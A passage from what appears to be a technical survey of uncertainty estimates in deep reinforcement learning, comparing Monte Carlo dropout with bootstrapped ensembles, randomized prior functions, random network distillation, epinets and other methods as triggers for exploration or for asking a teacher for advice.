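If each action has a single unit and p = 0.2, the agent errs in at least one round in ten. With ten units per action, this bound falls to about one round in 20 million, which is negligible. Osband and colleagues call the bound very conservative, and a rough calculation shows that the actual error rate can be far higher. Suppose each action's estimate uses 100 separate units, and the two actions have average rewards of 0.50 and 0.52. The dropout standard deviations are about 0.025 and 0.026, larger than the gap between the actions, so the agent picks the worse one in about 29% of rounds. This rate is the same after ten million rounds as after a thousand. If the better action's average reward is 0.60, the error rate is only about 0.5%, so a constant spread does little harm when one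 action is clearly best.

They also trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, on increasing amounts of data from a simple curve. The band of dropout predictions did not narrow, while an ensemble trained on random subsets of the data gave a much more sensible band.

Their reinforcement learning test is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and falls one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time reaches the reward of 1. With N = 20, an agent that moves at random needs about a million episodes to find it. Dropout failed to solve the larger grids within 50,000 episodes, even after the researchers tuned the dropout rate and tried drawing a new mask at every step or once per episode. The best setting dropped 90% of the units.

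This failure only partly supports the objection. Until an agent finds the reward, everything it has experienced is worth about zero, and dropout's spread around a prediction of zero can be close to zero. The agent may well have explored too little because its spread was too small, not because it failed to shrink. The next section covers the paper's remedy, an ensemble with built-in random preferences.

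### Why a familiar state can still get a lower score

If dropout's spread were unrelated to experience, nobody could have used it successfully as a trigger. The expression for the expected loss in the one-weight example explains why it is related after all. For any network and any input, the average squared error over masks splits into two parts:

average of (y − output)² = (y − mean output)² + variance of the output

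Ordinary dropout training thus penalises variance directly, weighting each input by its share of the data. A state that fills a tenth of the replay buffer gets ten times the weight of one that fills a hundredth, and variance at a state that never appears is not penalised.

Suppose there are two states, A worth 10 and B worth 0. The network has a bias b without dropout, one unit that is active only in A and another that is active only in B. Once b is fixed, each state is a copy of the one-weight example with a target of 10 − b or 0 − b, and the smallest loss it can reach is p times the square of that target. The best b minimises

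share of A · (10 − b)² + share of B · b²

which makes b the average value over the data, 10 times the share of A. With p = 0.2, the variance at each state is 16 times the square of the other state's share:

| Share of data in A / B | Bias b | Variance at A | Variance at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% / 10% | 9 | 0.16 | 12.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 9.9 | 0.0016 | 15.68 |

The common state gets a small spread and the rare one a large spread, as a trigger requires. This happens because the bias already fits the common state, so the rare one depends on a unit that dropout repeatedly switches off.

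The variance, however, depends on a state's share of the data, not on the number of visits. An agent with ten million transitions, 1% of them in B, has visited B 100,000 times, and the variance there is still 15.68. A trigger based on visit counts would have stopped firing long before. Shares must add up to one, so some states remain rare even as visits to every state increase. A state's share can also fall as a replay buffer discards old transitions, so the variance may gradually rise for a room that the agent left long ago.

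The example also depends on the values. If A and B were both worth 10, the bias would fit both and the variance would be zero in each, however rare B was. If there were a third state that the agent had never visited, with its own unit whose weight was still near zero, the network would output b on every pass and appear certain. Real networks probably do better, because their hidden units respond to many states. A new screen is then likely to activate well-used units in an unusual combination, and training has had no reason to reduce the noise from that combination. This would fit Gal and Ghahramani's earlier finding that the spread of a ReLU network grew with distance from the data. The tendency is not guaranteed, so a designer has to check it on the task at hand.

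The same split of the loss causes another difficulty, specific to learning from the Bellman equation. Imagine a corridor that always leads to a room the agent knows little about, with no reward on the way. Leaving discounting aside, the corridor is worth exactly what the room is worth, so the agent should be equally uncertain about both. Osband and colleagues show in their Lemma 2 that when training fits a random prediction X for the corridor to independent random targets Y from the room, the average of (X − Y)² is smallest when X has the same mean as Y and no variance. Training therefore pushes the corridor's spread towards zero, no matter how uncertain the room is. The lemma also applies to other approximate Bayesian methods that use this loss. If the corridor ends in two doors that the agent has never opened, the corridor may get a low uncertainty score just where advice about which door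 to take would be most useful.

### Tying the penalty and the dropout rate to the data

Lemma 1 assumes a fixed penalty, so it does not apply if the weight decay shrinks as data arrive, as the Bayesian derivation requires. In the one-weight example, however, shrinking the penalty makes the problem worse. With x = 1 and a penalty of w²/N, the mean output is 4.4 and the variance is 4.9 after one observation. After ten thousand observations, the penalty is close to zero, the mean is 8.0 and the variance is 16.0. The variance more than triples because a weaker penalty allows a larger weight, and the noise grows with the weight.

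In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and two co-authors accept this diagnosis, and they thank Osband for the discussions that led to the work. At a fixed dropout rate, they write, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and to remove it entirely it would have to set them to zero, which would stop it from fitting the data. Their remedy is to let training choose the dropout rate. The KL term of the derivation contains a part that depends on the rate alone, which everyone could ignore while p was constant. With that part restored, the objective for a layer of K units is

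average data loss + (1/N) · [ ((1 − p)l²/2) · ΣM² − K · H(p) ]

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a single on/off switch. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards one half, and it pulls harder in wide layers. The data loss pulls the rate towards zero, since noise makes predictions worse. As N grows the first pull weakens and the rate falls.

Training by gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly with p, which on/off switches do not provide. The method therefore replaces each switch with a number between 0 and 1, nearly always very close to one end:

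share of the unit switched off = sigmoid( [ log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u) ] / t )

Here u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant, 0.1 in the published code. With p = 0.2, the formula gives about 0.000001 for u = 0.5, so the unit stays on, and 0.9997 for u = 0.9, so the unit is off. The crossover is at u = 0.8, so the unit is off about a fifth of the time, which matches p. The gradient can pass through the formula, so training can adjust p.

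In the one-weight example, a learned rate solves the problem that Lemma 1 describes. With y = 10 as before, a noise standard deviation of 10 and no weight penalty, the best rate is 1/(1 + e^(N/2)), which is 0.38 after one observation and 0.007 after ten. The dropout variance falls from 23.5 to 0.66, while the posterior variance under a very broad prior falls only from 100 to 10, so the learned rate leads to overconfidence in this example. Osband and colleagues also say that the method improves the approximation in the long run but offers no guarantee of how fast or how closely it approaches the true posterior.

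The experiments in *Concrete Dropout* show the dropout rate falling in practice. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on points scattered around a straight line, the rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4 as the number of points grew from 10 to 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell. On handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the later layers changed little.

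For control, the researchers returned to the cart and pendulum, where the original dropout model of the physics had used a fixed rate of 0.1. When the rates were learned instead, they fell as the agent completed more episodes, and so did the model's uncertainty about the position and speed of both cart and pendulum, measured on held-out data. The agent matched the original's total reward of 16.5 over 25 time steps. The result shows that an agent can adjust its rate without a restart or a hand-planned schedule, but not that a spread that shrinks with experience leads to better decisions. Because the network predicted physical measurements, the experiment also does not test how a learned rate behaves when the targets include the agent's own estimates, as they do in a DQN.

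Even if the method worked perfectly, all states would still share a single dropout rate in each layer. When an agent spends another hundred thousand steps in familiar rooms, N rises and the rate falls, so the spread also tends to shrink for rooms the agent has never entered. The learned rate depends on how much data the agent has, and only the weights can make the spread depend on which states the data came from.

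### Is the spread a posterior at all?

Monte Carlo dropout had become a popular way in medical imaging to add uncertainty estimates to a network with no extra effort. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) examines which settings of the weights have nonzero probability under the method. Each mask only sets some of the fitted weights to zero, so P weights allow at most 2ᴾ combinations, and every other setting has probability zero. The distribution always has many separate peaks, even if the true posterior has only one, and their positions depend on the fitted weights and the zeros, not on what the data leave undecided.

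They tested this on a problem with a known answer. A curve was the sum of ten bumps at fixed positions with random heights, and the methods had to recover the heights from noisy points. Dropout on ten heights gives 1,024 possible curves, and none of them matched the true curve. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to dropout's approximation was infinite, while for approximations built from normal distributions it was between 0.8 and 4.2.

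The infinite figure is less damaging than it sounds. Any finite set of curves, including an ensemble of five networks, will almost certainly miss a true curve that can vary continuously. A trigger needs only a spread that is larger where the agent knows less, so none of the passes has to be exactly right.

Le Folgoc and colleagues' reinterpretation of the method matters more for triggers. They argue that Monte Carlo dropout amounts to Bayesian inference in a different model, where every weight has an extra on/off switch. A full treatment of that model would use the data to update the probability of each switch. Monte Carlo dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior, using the probability the designer chose at the start. On this reading, the spread fails to shrink because the randomness in the passes comes from a distribution that the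 data never update. Learning the dropout rate, as in *Concrete Dropout*, supplies part of the missing update by fitting one probability for a whole layer.

### Two benchmarks of dropout as a guide to exploration

Two groups tested whether dropout works well despite the theoretical objections by comparing it with other methods in tasks where an agent's uncertainty determines what data it collects. Both used Thompson sampling, which only needs the spread to be sensible across the actions available in one state. A trigger has to compare the spread across states, so these results bear on triggers only indirectly.

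*Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared methods on contextual bandits, a simplified form of reinforcement learning. At each step the agent sees a description of the situation, picks an action and receives a reward, but its choice does not affect later situations. The targets are therefore real rewards, and Lemma 2 does not apply. The researchers built bandit problems from eight real datasets and ran each method 50 times per problem. The neural methods used the same network architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and normally trained for a short period after every 20 decisions. Most methods had one version with settings guessed in advance and two versions tuned on one of the datasets, Mushroom or Statlog.

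They ranked more than 50 such versions by regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not always taking the best action. Lower ranks are better:

| Method | Guessed settings | Tuned on Mushroom | Tuned on Statlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 | 26.4 |
| Network that always takes its best guess | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Same network with epsilon-greedy | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Ensemble | 22.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
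| NeuralLinear | 22.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 |

NeuralLinear trains an ordinary network and then fits an exact Bayesian linear model to the outputs of its last hidden layer, so its posterior does narrow as data arrive. Dropout with guessed settings did worse than a network that never deliberately explored, but after tuning on Mushroom it did better than every version of epsilon-greedy. This dependence on settings is a practical problem for an agent that learns a task only once, because it has no chance to tune on that task.

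Even the good result is hard to attribute to uncertainty, because the dropout agents used dropout both in training and when choosing actions. Riquelme and colleagues regret not including an agent that used it only in training. Without that comparison, the gain could still be due to less overfitting.

Many of the real datasets needed little exploration, so the researchers also designed a problem that needs a lot. Each situation is a point in a disc, and the agent chooses among five actions. One safe action gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. The other four give about 1.0, except in an outer ring, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50. If the ring starts at 95% of the radius, just under 10% of the points fall in it. With guessed settings, dropout again did worse than the network that always picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Dropout tuned on Mushroom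 beat all versions of that network but was far from the best methods. NeuralLinear's regret was almost ten times lower than that of most of the neural alternatives. The one-weight example suggests a reason for dropout's results. Each pass predicts either the fitted value or zero, never a reward higher than the agent has already seen, so the agent has no reason to check whether an action that has given 1.0 might give 50 elsewhere. Networks with many weights can predict higher rewards than they have seen, but they may still have some of this bias toward low predictions.

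Theoretically purer methods did not always rank higher in the benchmark. Bayes by Backprop learns a separate mean and variance for every weight, so in principle its uncertainty can shrink to nothing. Yet its versions ranked between 34 and 40, behind all three versions of dropout. Riquelme and colleagues attributed much of this poor performance to training that stopped before the variances had converged. An agent that must act after every few training steps may do better with a crude spread that is available at once than with a principled one that takes too long to compute.

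*Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić, 2017) found the opposite in a test on dialogue systems. It trained agents to help a simulated user find a restaurant in Cambridge. The state was a list of 268 numbers summarising what the user probably wanted, and the agent chose among 14 kinds of reply in conversations of at most 25 turns. All the deep agents were DQNs with hidden layers of 130 and 50 units. The uncertainty-based agents explored by Thompson sampling, and the baseline used epsilon-greedy. The paper also compared them with GPSARSA, an established method that computes its uncertainty from a statistical model of the Q-values and becomes slow as dialogues accumulate.

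Over 4,000 training dialogues, Bayes by Backprop learned about as fast as GPSARSA and reached a similar success rate, but it had three times as many parameters as the baseline. Dropout learned no faster or more steadily than epsilon-greedy. The same was true of an ensemble whose members shared most of their layers, so the problem was not specific to dropout.

The researchers then trained the agents with simulated speech recognition errors in 15% of the user's inputs and tested them with errors in 45%, which puts an agent in situations unlike most of those it learned from. GPSARSA did best, with Bayes by Backprop close behind. The others did much worse, and of these only the plain epsilon-greedy DQN caught up by the end of training.

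Tegho and colleagues also tried a dropout rate that adjusted itself during training, but it did not make learning more efficient either. If a fixed rate had been the main obstacle, this version should have learned faster. These results are averages of three runs on one task, so they are weak evidence about which of dropout's problems limited the agents' learning.

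## 2016–2026: other ways to detect states an agent has rarely visited

Dropout produces varying outputs by randomly dropping units from one network. An alternative is to train several networks and see where they disagree. Networks that fit the same data should agree in states the agent knows well. In states that none of them has trained on, their outputs depend on how the designer made the networks differ, and most of the methods below address how to create those differences.

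### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) adapts a standard statistical procedure, the bootstrap. The bootstrap resamples a dataset with replacement many times and recomputes an estimate each time. The spread of the results approximates the estimate's uncertainty. Bootstrapped DQN applies this to a Q-network that splits near its output into K "heads", each with its own Q-values. Every transition in the replay buffer carries K on/off flags, and head k trains only on the transitions whose k-th flag is on. The researchers liken this to dropout with a mask that stays fixed for each piece of data, whereas ordinary dropout draws a new mask on every pass.

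At the start of each episode, a Bootstrapped DQN agent picks one head at random and takes the action that head gives the highest value until the episode ends. Suppose a reward lies 20 steps to the right, and in every state half the heads give going right the highest value. An agent that drew a new head at each step would go right all 20 times in about one in a million episodes. An agent that follows one head for the whole episode reaches the reward on the first try if that head gives going right the highest value in every state. Researchers call this deep exploration. Osband and Blundell's team tested it on chains of increasing length, with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. Bootstrapped DQN was the only method that coped with long chains. The same network failed when it drew a new head at every step or combined the heads into one policy.

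On 49 Atari games, a DQN with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than standard DQN, though their best scores were about the same. It ran only about 20% slower than standard DQN on one machine, because the heads share the layers that process the image.

On Atari, however, the probability that a flag was on made almost no difference, so the researchers set it to 1 to save computation. All ten heads then learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and their targets. Each head has its own target network, so small initial differences can grow. In a state the agent has never visited, any disagreement comes from the starting weights. The researchers found this sufficient in their experiments but warned that it would not be in every situation.

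Disagreement between a network's heads fails to identify unfamiliar states when rewards are rare. If the agent has received only zero rewards, every head can learn to output zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The disagreement then disappears, along with the agent's incentive to explore those states. A trigger that used this disagreement as its score, as some later advice-seeking agents do, would also give an unfamiliar room a low score.

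### A fixed random function in every member

The remedy in the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues is to build the disagreement in. Each ensemble member is the sum of a network that learns and a second network that never does:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Here p_k, called a randomized prior function, is a network with fixed random weights, and β sets its influence. Training adjusts f_k to fit the sum to the data, so in familiar states f_k cancels out p_k's contribution. Where there are no data, training doesn't make f_k cancel it, and the members differ because their random functions differ.

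The one-weight example shows that this gives the right amount of disagreement in a simple case. As before, the noise has variance 1 and the prior has variance 100, so each member's fixed part is a random number with a standard deviation of 10. Say two members draw 12 and −7. Before any data, these are their predictions. Then one observation of 10 arrives. Each member adds its own random noise to it, giving targets of, say, 10.4 and 9.1, and fits its learned part with a small penalty on size. Its prediction becomes

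(noisy target + fixed part/100) / 1.01

which is 10.42 for the first member and 8.94 for the second. Over many members and n observations the variance is 1/(n + 1/100), exactly the posterior variance in the earlier comparison with dropout. Osband and colleagues prove that the procedure draws exact samples from the posterior for any linear model with normally distributed noise. For deep networks they offer experiments instead.

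The main experiment used the grid on which dropout had failed, later called DeepSea, where an agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step. It tested ensembles of 20 small networks on grids of up to 60 rows, with up to 500,000 episodes. On a grid of N rows, an agent that moves at random needs about 2ᴺ episodes, while the number needed by the ensemble with randomized priors grew roughly as N³. Neither a plain bootstrapped ensemble nor one with a penalty for moving away from its initial weights scaled this well. The prior works because, when the agent reaches a new cell, some member of the ensemble is likely to give the unexplored cells beyond it a value high enough to outweigh the small penalties for moving right. The agent heads for those cells when that member chooses the actions.

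Surprisingly, agents that added an exploration bonus computed from exact visit counts scaled much worse than the ensemble with priors. Such a bonus makes the agent try every poor branch until the bonus wears off. So although counting is a good model for a trigger's score, it does not by itself produce efficient exploration.

In a harder version of the pole-balancing task, the pole starts hanging down, moving the cart incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and centred. Only the ensemble with priors achieved a positive total. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, the results depended heavily on β. A trigger would also depend heavily on β, which largely determines how high the score is in a state the agent has never seen.

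### Novelty as prediction error

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a fixed random network without any ensemble. The fixed network t turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network g trains on the states the agent visits and learns to reproduce t's output. The score is the error that remains:

score(s) = squared distance between g(s) and t(s)

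Random network distillation trains a network g to match the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network t, and uses g's error as a novelty score. The error is near zero in states the agent has visited many times and usually large in states unlike any in g's training data. Chance outcomes do not keep it high, because t always gives the same output for the same state. If the agent sees a die being rolled, for example, g only has to learn t's output for an image of each face. Used as an exploration bonus, the score took an agent past the average human result on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

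Random network distillation is closely related to randomized priors. If one ensemble member is trained to predict zero everywhere, its learned part has to become the negative of its fixed part. The method measures the error that remains in unfamiliar states.

This novelty score is attractive as a trigger because it requires only one pass through each of two networks and does not change with the size of the rewards. Its weakness is that an agent may already know a lot about a state it has never visited. Osband and colleagues make this point about methods based on how often similar states occur, using an example in which the reward is a weighted sum of the state's features. Suppose an agent has visited the state (1, 0) a thousand times and learned that its average reward is 3. The agent can then work out that the new state (2, 0) has a reward of 6. A novelty score would still be high there,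 so an agent that used it to decide when to ask for advice would ask unnecessarily.

### When a Q-value is uncertain because later ones are

Novelty scores can also be low in states whose Q-values are uncertain. If an agent often visits a corridor but rarely enters the room it leads to, the corridor's novelty score is low, but its Q-value is as uncertain as the room's.

Lemma 2 described how training can lose this uncertainty, and an ensemble avoids the problem only if its members keep separate targets. Suppose two members value the room at 3 and 7. If both train on the average, 5, both will value the corridor at 5, and they will no longer disagree. If each trains on its own estimate, one will value the corridor at 3 and the other at 7, which preserves the uncertainty. For this reason, every head of bootstrapped DQN has its own target network, and every member with a randomized prior includes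 its own fixed function in its targets.

In 2017 Brendan O'Donoghue and three colleagues, Osband among them, proposed calculating the effect directly. Their uncertainty Bellman equation has the same form as the ordinary one, with variances in place of values:

u(s, a) = local uncertainty(s, a) + γ² · average of u over the next state and action

The local term covers what the agent doesn't know about the immediate reward and the next state. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If the local uncertainty is 0.01 at each of three corridor steps and 4 in the room, then the uncertainty at the start of the corridor is 4.03, ignoring discounting. Under the paper's assumptions, the solution u is an upper bound on the posterior variance of the Q-value.

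Adding up variances also gives a tighter bound than adding up exploration bonuses, which behave like standard deviations. Over 100 steps with a local standard deviation of 1, the bonuses add up to 100. The variances also add up to 100, but that implies a standard deviation of 10. Replacing epsilon-greedy exploration with this method improved DQN on 51 of 57 Atari games.

It is not clear that a trigger should always count uncertainty inherited from later states. An agent in the corridor may have no sensible choice but to keep walking, and a teacher's advice would be more useful at the doors. But if the corridor forks, the agent needs to know that it is uncertain about what lies down each branch before it chooses.

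### Two networks to separate ignorance from chance

Ensembles of ordinary Q-networks estimate an average reward but not how widely outcomes vary. Distributional reinforcement learning, a family of methods that became popular around 2017, estimates the whole range of outcomes, but the width of that range does not measure how much the agent has left to learn. Osband and colleagues give the example of a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, a Bayesian becomes increasingly certain that the chance of heads is about one half, while the estimated distribution of outcomes stays split between 0 and 1.

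Clements and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their networks output N quantiles of the total reward for each action. With three quantiles, these are the values that the total falls below 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. Two networks, A and B, learn the same quantiles from different random starting points, and two formulas compare them:

epistemic = ½ · average over quantiles of (A's quantile − B's quantile)²

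aleatoric = covariance between A's quantiles and B's quantiles

| State | A's quantiles | B's quantiles | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, random outcome | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Never visited | −4, 1, 6 | 3, 0, 3 | 9.8 | 0 |

In the first row, both networks have learned about the same spread of outcomes, at slightly different levels. In the second row, their outputs are arbitrary. An agent using only A's quantiles would compute an aleatoric variance of 16.7 for a state it has learned nothing about. The covariance avoids this because the two networks' independent errors cancel out on average. With only two networks, though, a single estimate can be far off, so the method relies on averaging over many quantiles to make it more stable.

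The agent built on these estimates has a third network that learns the values. If the agent should avoid risk, it subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's value. It then explores by adding random noise in proportion to the epistemic standard deviation. In a small grid, the shortest route ran along a cliff, and wind knocked the agent off with a probability of 5% when it stood on the ledge. The cliff route was worth 4.8 on average and the safe route exactly 4. An agent that measured risk by the covariance fell less often during training than one that used a single network's quantiles. The single-network agent overestimated the risk and took longer to settle on the safe route.

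On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the risk-neutral version clearly outperformed DQN, bootstrapped DQN and QR-DQN, averaged over ten training runs per game. It is based on QR-DQN, a distributional method, and differs from it only in how it chooses actions. Even at the end of training, 10% to 20% of the new agent's actions were exploratory. That much random exploration would have hurt QR-DQN, so the new agent was evidently exploring where it did little harm. An earlier version of the work found a smaller benefit on four full Atari games, where an agent using the same estimates beat bootstrapped DQN but only matched QR-DQN.

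In that earlier version, Clements and colleagues also trained an agent on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and recorded its epistemic score throughout a test game. The score jumped when a random move put the agent in a position from which it would lose a life, when it nearly missed the ball, and when a display fault hid the ball behind some bricks. The score also tended to rise during the game, because late positions vary more than early ones. This is a single game, but the jumps came when help would have been useful.

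Both auxiliary networks learn from the same targets, so their disagreement doesn't include the uncertainty of later states. Clements and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the score still identifies actions the agent has rarely tried. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) objects instead that the gap between two constantly changing networks is only a local measure. It trains a single network to output the parameters of a distribution from which both uncertainties can be calculated. This agent learned faster and scored higher on MinAtar than the two-network agent. The test left out MinAtar's usual 10% chance of repeating the previous action, so the games were less random than in the standard version.

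### One network with a random index

An ensemble of 20 networks takes about 20 times the memory of one. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), a DeepMind team looked for a way to get the same disagreement from a single large network. An epistemic neural network takes an extra input z, called an index, which the agent draws at random. If the output changes with z, the network is uncertain. Dropout fits this description, with the mask as the index, and so does an ensemble, with the number of the member. The team's own design, the epinet, adds a small network to a conventional one:

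output(s, z) = base network(s) + small trained network(features of s, z) + fixed random network(s, z)

The features come from the base network's last layers, and the fixed part acts as a randomized prior. The agent draws one index z for each episode. In training, the target for a given z comes from the target network with the same z, so if the output for z is high in the room, it is also high in the corridor.

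The team argues that the quality of such a network depends on its joint predictions, meaning its predictions for several outcomes together. For example, suppose that every slot machine in a set pays 1 with probability one half, except for a new machine that is equally likely to always pay or never pay. For a single pull, the correct prediction is 50% for every machine. For two pulls of an ordinary machine, all four combinations of wins and losses are equally likely, while two pulls of the new one give either two wins or two losses. One pull of the new machine therefore reveals whether it always pays, but only an agent that predicts pairs of pulls can tell that this makes it worth trying.

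In a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, the agents' performance correlated with the quality of their networks' joint predictions (0.73) but not with the quality of their single predictions (−0.01). The same pattern held across a collection of small reinforcement learning tasks, where the epinet performed about as well as large ensembles with randomized priors while using orders of magnitude less computation. Only these two kinds of agent succeeded consistently on the hardest versions of the grid.

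Dropout scored about the same as a plain DQN, and so did an ensemble without priors. According to the training loss in the paper, the dropout agent used the same mask for a prediction and its target, which should let uncertainty pass from later states to earlier ones, but this was evidently not enough to improve its score. The epinet's performance depends on the scale of its fixed random network, which the team had to set for each task from 100 steps of random play.

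### The 2026 methods: the last layer, and invented data

Another way to avoid an ensemble is to train one network as usual and treat only its last layer as uncertain. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that first learns from recorded data and then keeps learning by acting. The agent's policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.

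The paper used the Laplace approximation, which finds the best weights and then measures how sharply the loss rises around them (its curvature). A steep rise means that other weights fit the data much worse. With one weight w and a loss of (y − w)²/2 summed over n observations, the curvature is n, and the approximate posterior variance is 1/n. The variance therefore shrinks with experience, as it should, provided that the loss is a sum, as it is in the paper's proof. If the loss were an average, the curvature would be 1 for any amount of data, and the method would have the same fault that Lemma 1 identifies in dropout.

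The agent draws five versions of the last layer, which give five policies, and samples its action from a normal distribution that is wider where the five disagree. Another term widens the distribution when the observed state differs from the one the agent predicted. In a simulation of a hopping robot, removing the epistemic part lowered the average score from 88.2 to 83.4. When the friction changed between the recorded data and the live task, the same removal lowered the score from 48.0 to 30.8. The standard deviations were between 3 and 4, so only the second drop is clearly larger than the noise. The approximation took five minutes of a four-hour training run, and the five draws added about 3% to the time per action.

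A last-layer method can fail to detect new states because its variance depends on the features that the earlier layers produce. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, points out that if these layers have trained only on failures, they may map every unvisited state to features near zero, which makes the variance near zero too. In his test on the 20-row grid, neither a Q-network with an exact Bayesian last layer nor a plain DQN ever found the reward. NeuralLinear works in nearly the same way but did very well in the bandit benchmark, where the agent's choices did not determine which situations it saw, so the earlier layers trained on a representative sample. The agent of Bui and colleagues has a similar advantage because its features come from a large recorded dataset. The epinet also uses features from the last layers,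 but its fixed random part acts on the raw input and so still varies in new states.

Vashishtha's method places the uncertainty in the data instead of the network's weights. To draw one plausible network, it gives the real observations random weights, adds a set of invented observations, and trains on the mixture. On average, the invented observations make up (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) of the total weight, where α is a constant and n is the number of real observations. With α = 3, this share is 100% before any data arrive and 4% after 96 observations. The method is based on the Dirichlet process, a standard probability distribution over distributions.

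For reinforcement learning, the agent generates 50 artificial transitions before each episode, with random states, actions and next states, and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It trains briefly on these and on real transitions, then uses the result to act for the whole episode. The method departs from the theory by increasing n only for surprising transitions, because if n counted every transition, thousands of uneventful failures would soon outweigh the artificial data.

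On the 20-row grid, this agent learned the best policy in about 600 episodes in all ten runs, while an ensemble of 20 networks with randomized priors took about 5,200. Without the invented data, the agent never found the reward. The full agent needed about 1,900 episodes on a 50-row grid.

Part of this success comes from optimism, however. The invented rewards average 0.5, while nearly every real reward in the task is zero or slightly negative. When Vashishtha drew the invented rewards from a normal distribution centred on zero, the agent failed in every run. It succeeded again when he took the highest of ten such draws. The invented states also come from a list of the grid's cells, which an agent that learns from a screen does not have.

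### Scores and costs compared with dropout's

Vashishtha also compared several methods on a task where the right answer is easy to see. He trained small networks on 300 points arranged in a ring and computed the mutual information score inside the empty centre and on the ring itself:

| Method | Score in the empty centre | Score on the ring | Ratio | Training time for ten samples (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
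| Dirichlet process | 1.41 | 0.18 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble with randomized priors | 0.54 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Dropout's score was higher in the centre than where data were plentiful, as a trigger requires, and in the centre it also exceeded the plain ensemble's. But it was high in both regions, which leaves less room for a threshold between them. The figures favour the Dirichlet process because its invented points covered the centre with widely scattered values, so the designer had in effect built in uncertainty there. This objection applies less to the ranking of the other methods, although that ranking rests on one task with two-dimensional inputs.

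The number of networks and passes each method needs for a score differs more than the training times suggest:

| Method | What the agent trains | Passes for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1 network | T passes, typically 5 to 100 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1 shared body with about 10 heads | 1 through the body, 1 per head |
| Randomized priors | about 20 networks, plus 20 fixed ones | 1 through each of the 40 |
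| Random network distillation | 1 extra network, plus a fixed one | 1 through each of the 2 |
| Clements and colleagues | 2 extra networks | 1 through each of the 2 |
| Epinet | 1 network with a small addition | 1 through the base, several through the addition |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 network | 1 through the body, about 5 through the last layer |
| Dirichlet process | 1 network per sample | 1 per sample |

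Vashishtha's agent, in the last row, explores by Thompson sampling, which needs only one plausible network per episode. It therefore trains just one network and takes 0.43 milliseconds per step, against 0.38 for a plain DQN and 1.05 for the ensemble with priors. A trigger needs a spread of predictions, which one network can't provide. An agent that used this method to decide when to ask for help would have to train several networks, using about as much computation as an ensemble.

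Dropout saves training time and memory. In the ring test, it trained about eight times faster than the ensemble with priors, and it needs no extra networks. It has little advantage when the agent computes a score, because ten dropout passes through a whole network take as much computation as one pass through each of ten networks. Bootstrapped heads take less computation, since the layers that process the image run only once. Dropout can match them if the designer applies it only to the final layers, but then the earlier layers contribute nothing to the spread.

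## 2017–2020: asking a teacher when uncertain

Companies often run dialogue systems on hand-written rules, which work acceptably from the first day but never improve. A system that learns from its users serves them badly at first, and they may leave before it has learned much. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined the two approaches in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, using the rules as teacher to a DQN student. The disagreement between the student's dropout passes determined how often it consulted the rules.

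The task was to help a simulated user find a restaurant in Cambridge, and the student chose among 16 kinds of reply. The teacher followed three rules. It asked the user to confirm a detail when the system was between 10% and 60% sure it had understood that detail. If there was no such detail, it offered a restaurant if the user had probably stated at least one requirement, and otherwise it asked for a requirement. These rules succeeded in 69.5% of dialogues.

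The student had no advice budget because it could consult the rules freely. The difficulty was deciding when to stop consulting them. If it stopped too early, it would serve users badly, but if it always followed the rules, it couldn't do better than 69.5%.

The teacher sometimes replaced the student's action with its own, and the resulting transition went into a separate replay buffer for the teacher's examples. It also adjusted the reward in every turn, adding 0.05 if the student's action matched its rules and subtracting 0.05 if it did not. Each turn normally had a reward of −0.05, so the total for the turn was 0 when the student agreed with the teacher and −0.1 when it disagreed. A successful dialogue earned a reward of 1.

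### Counting votes instead of measuring variance

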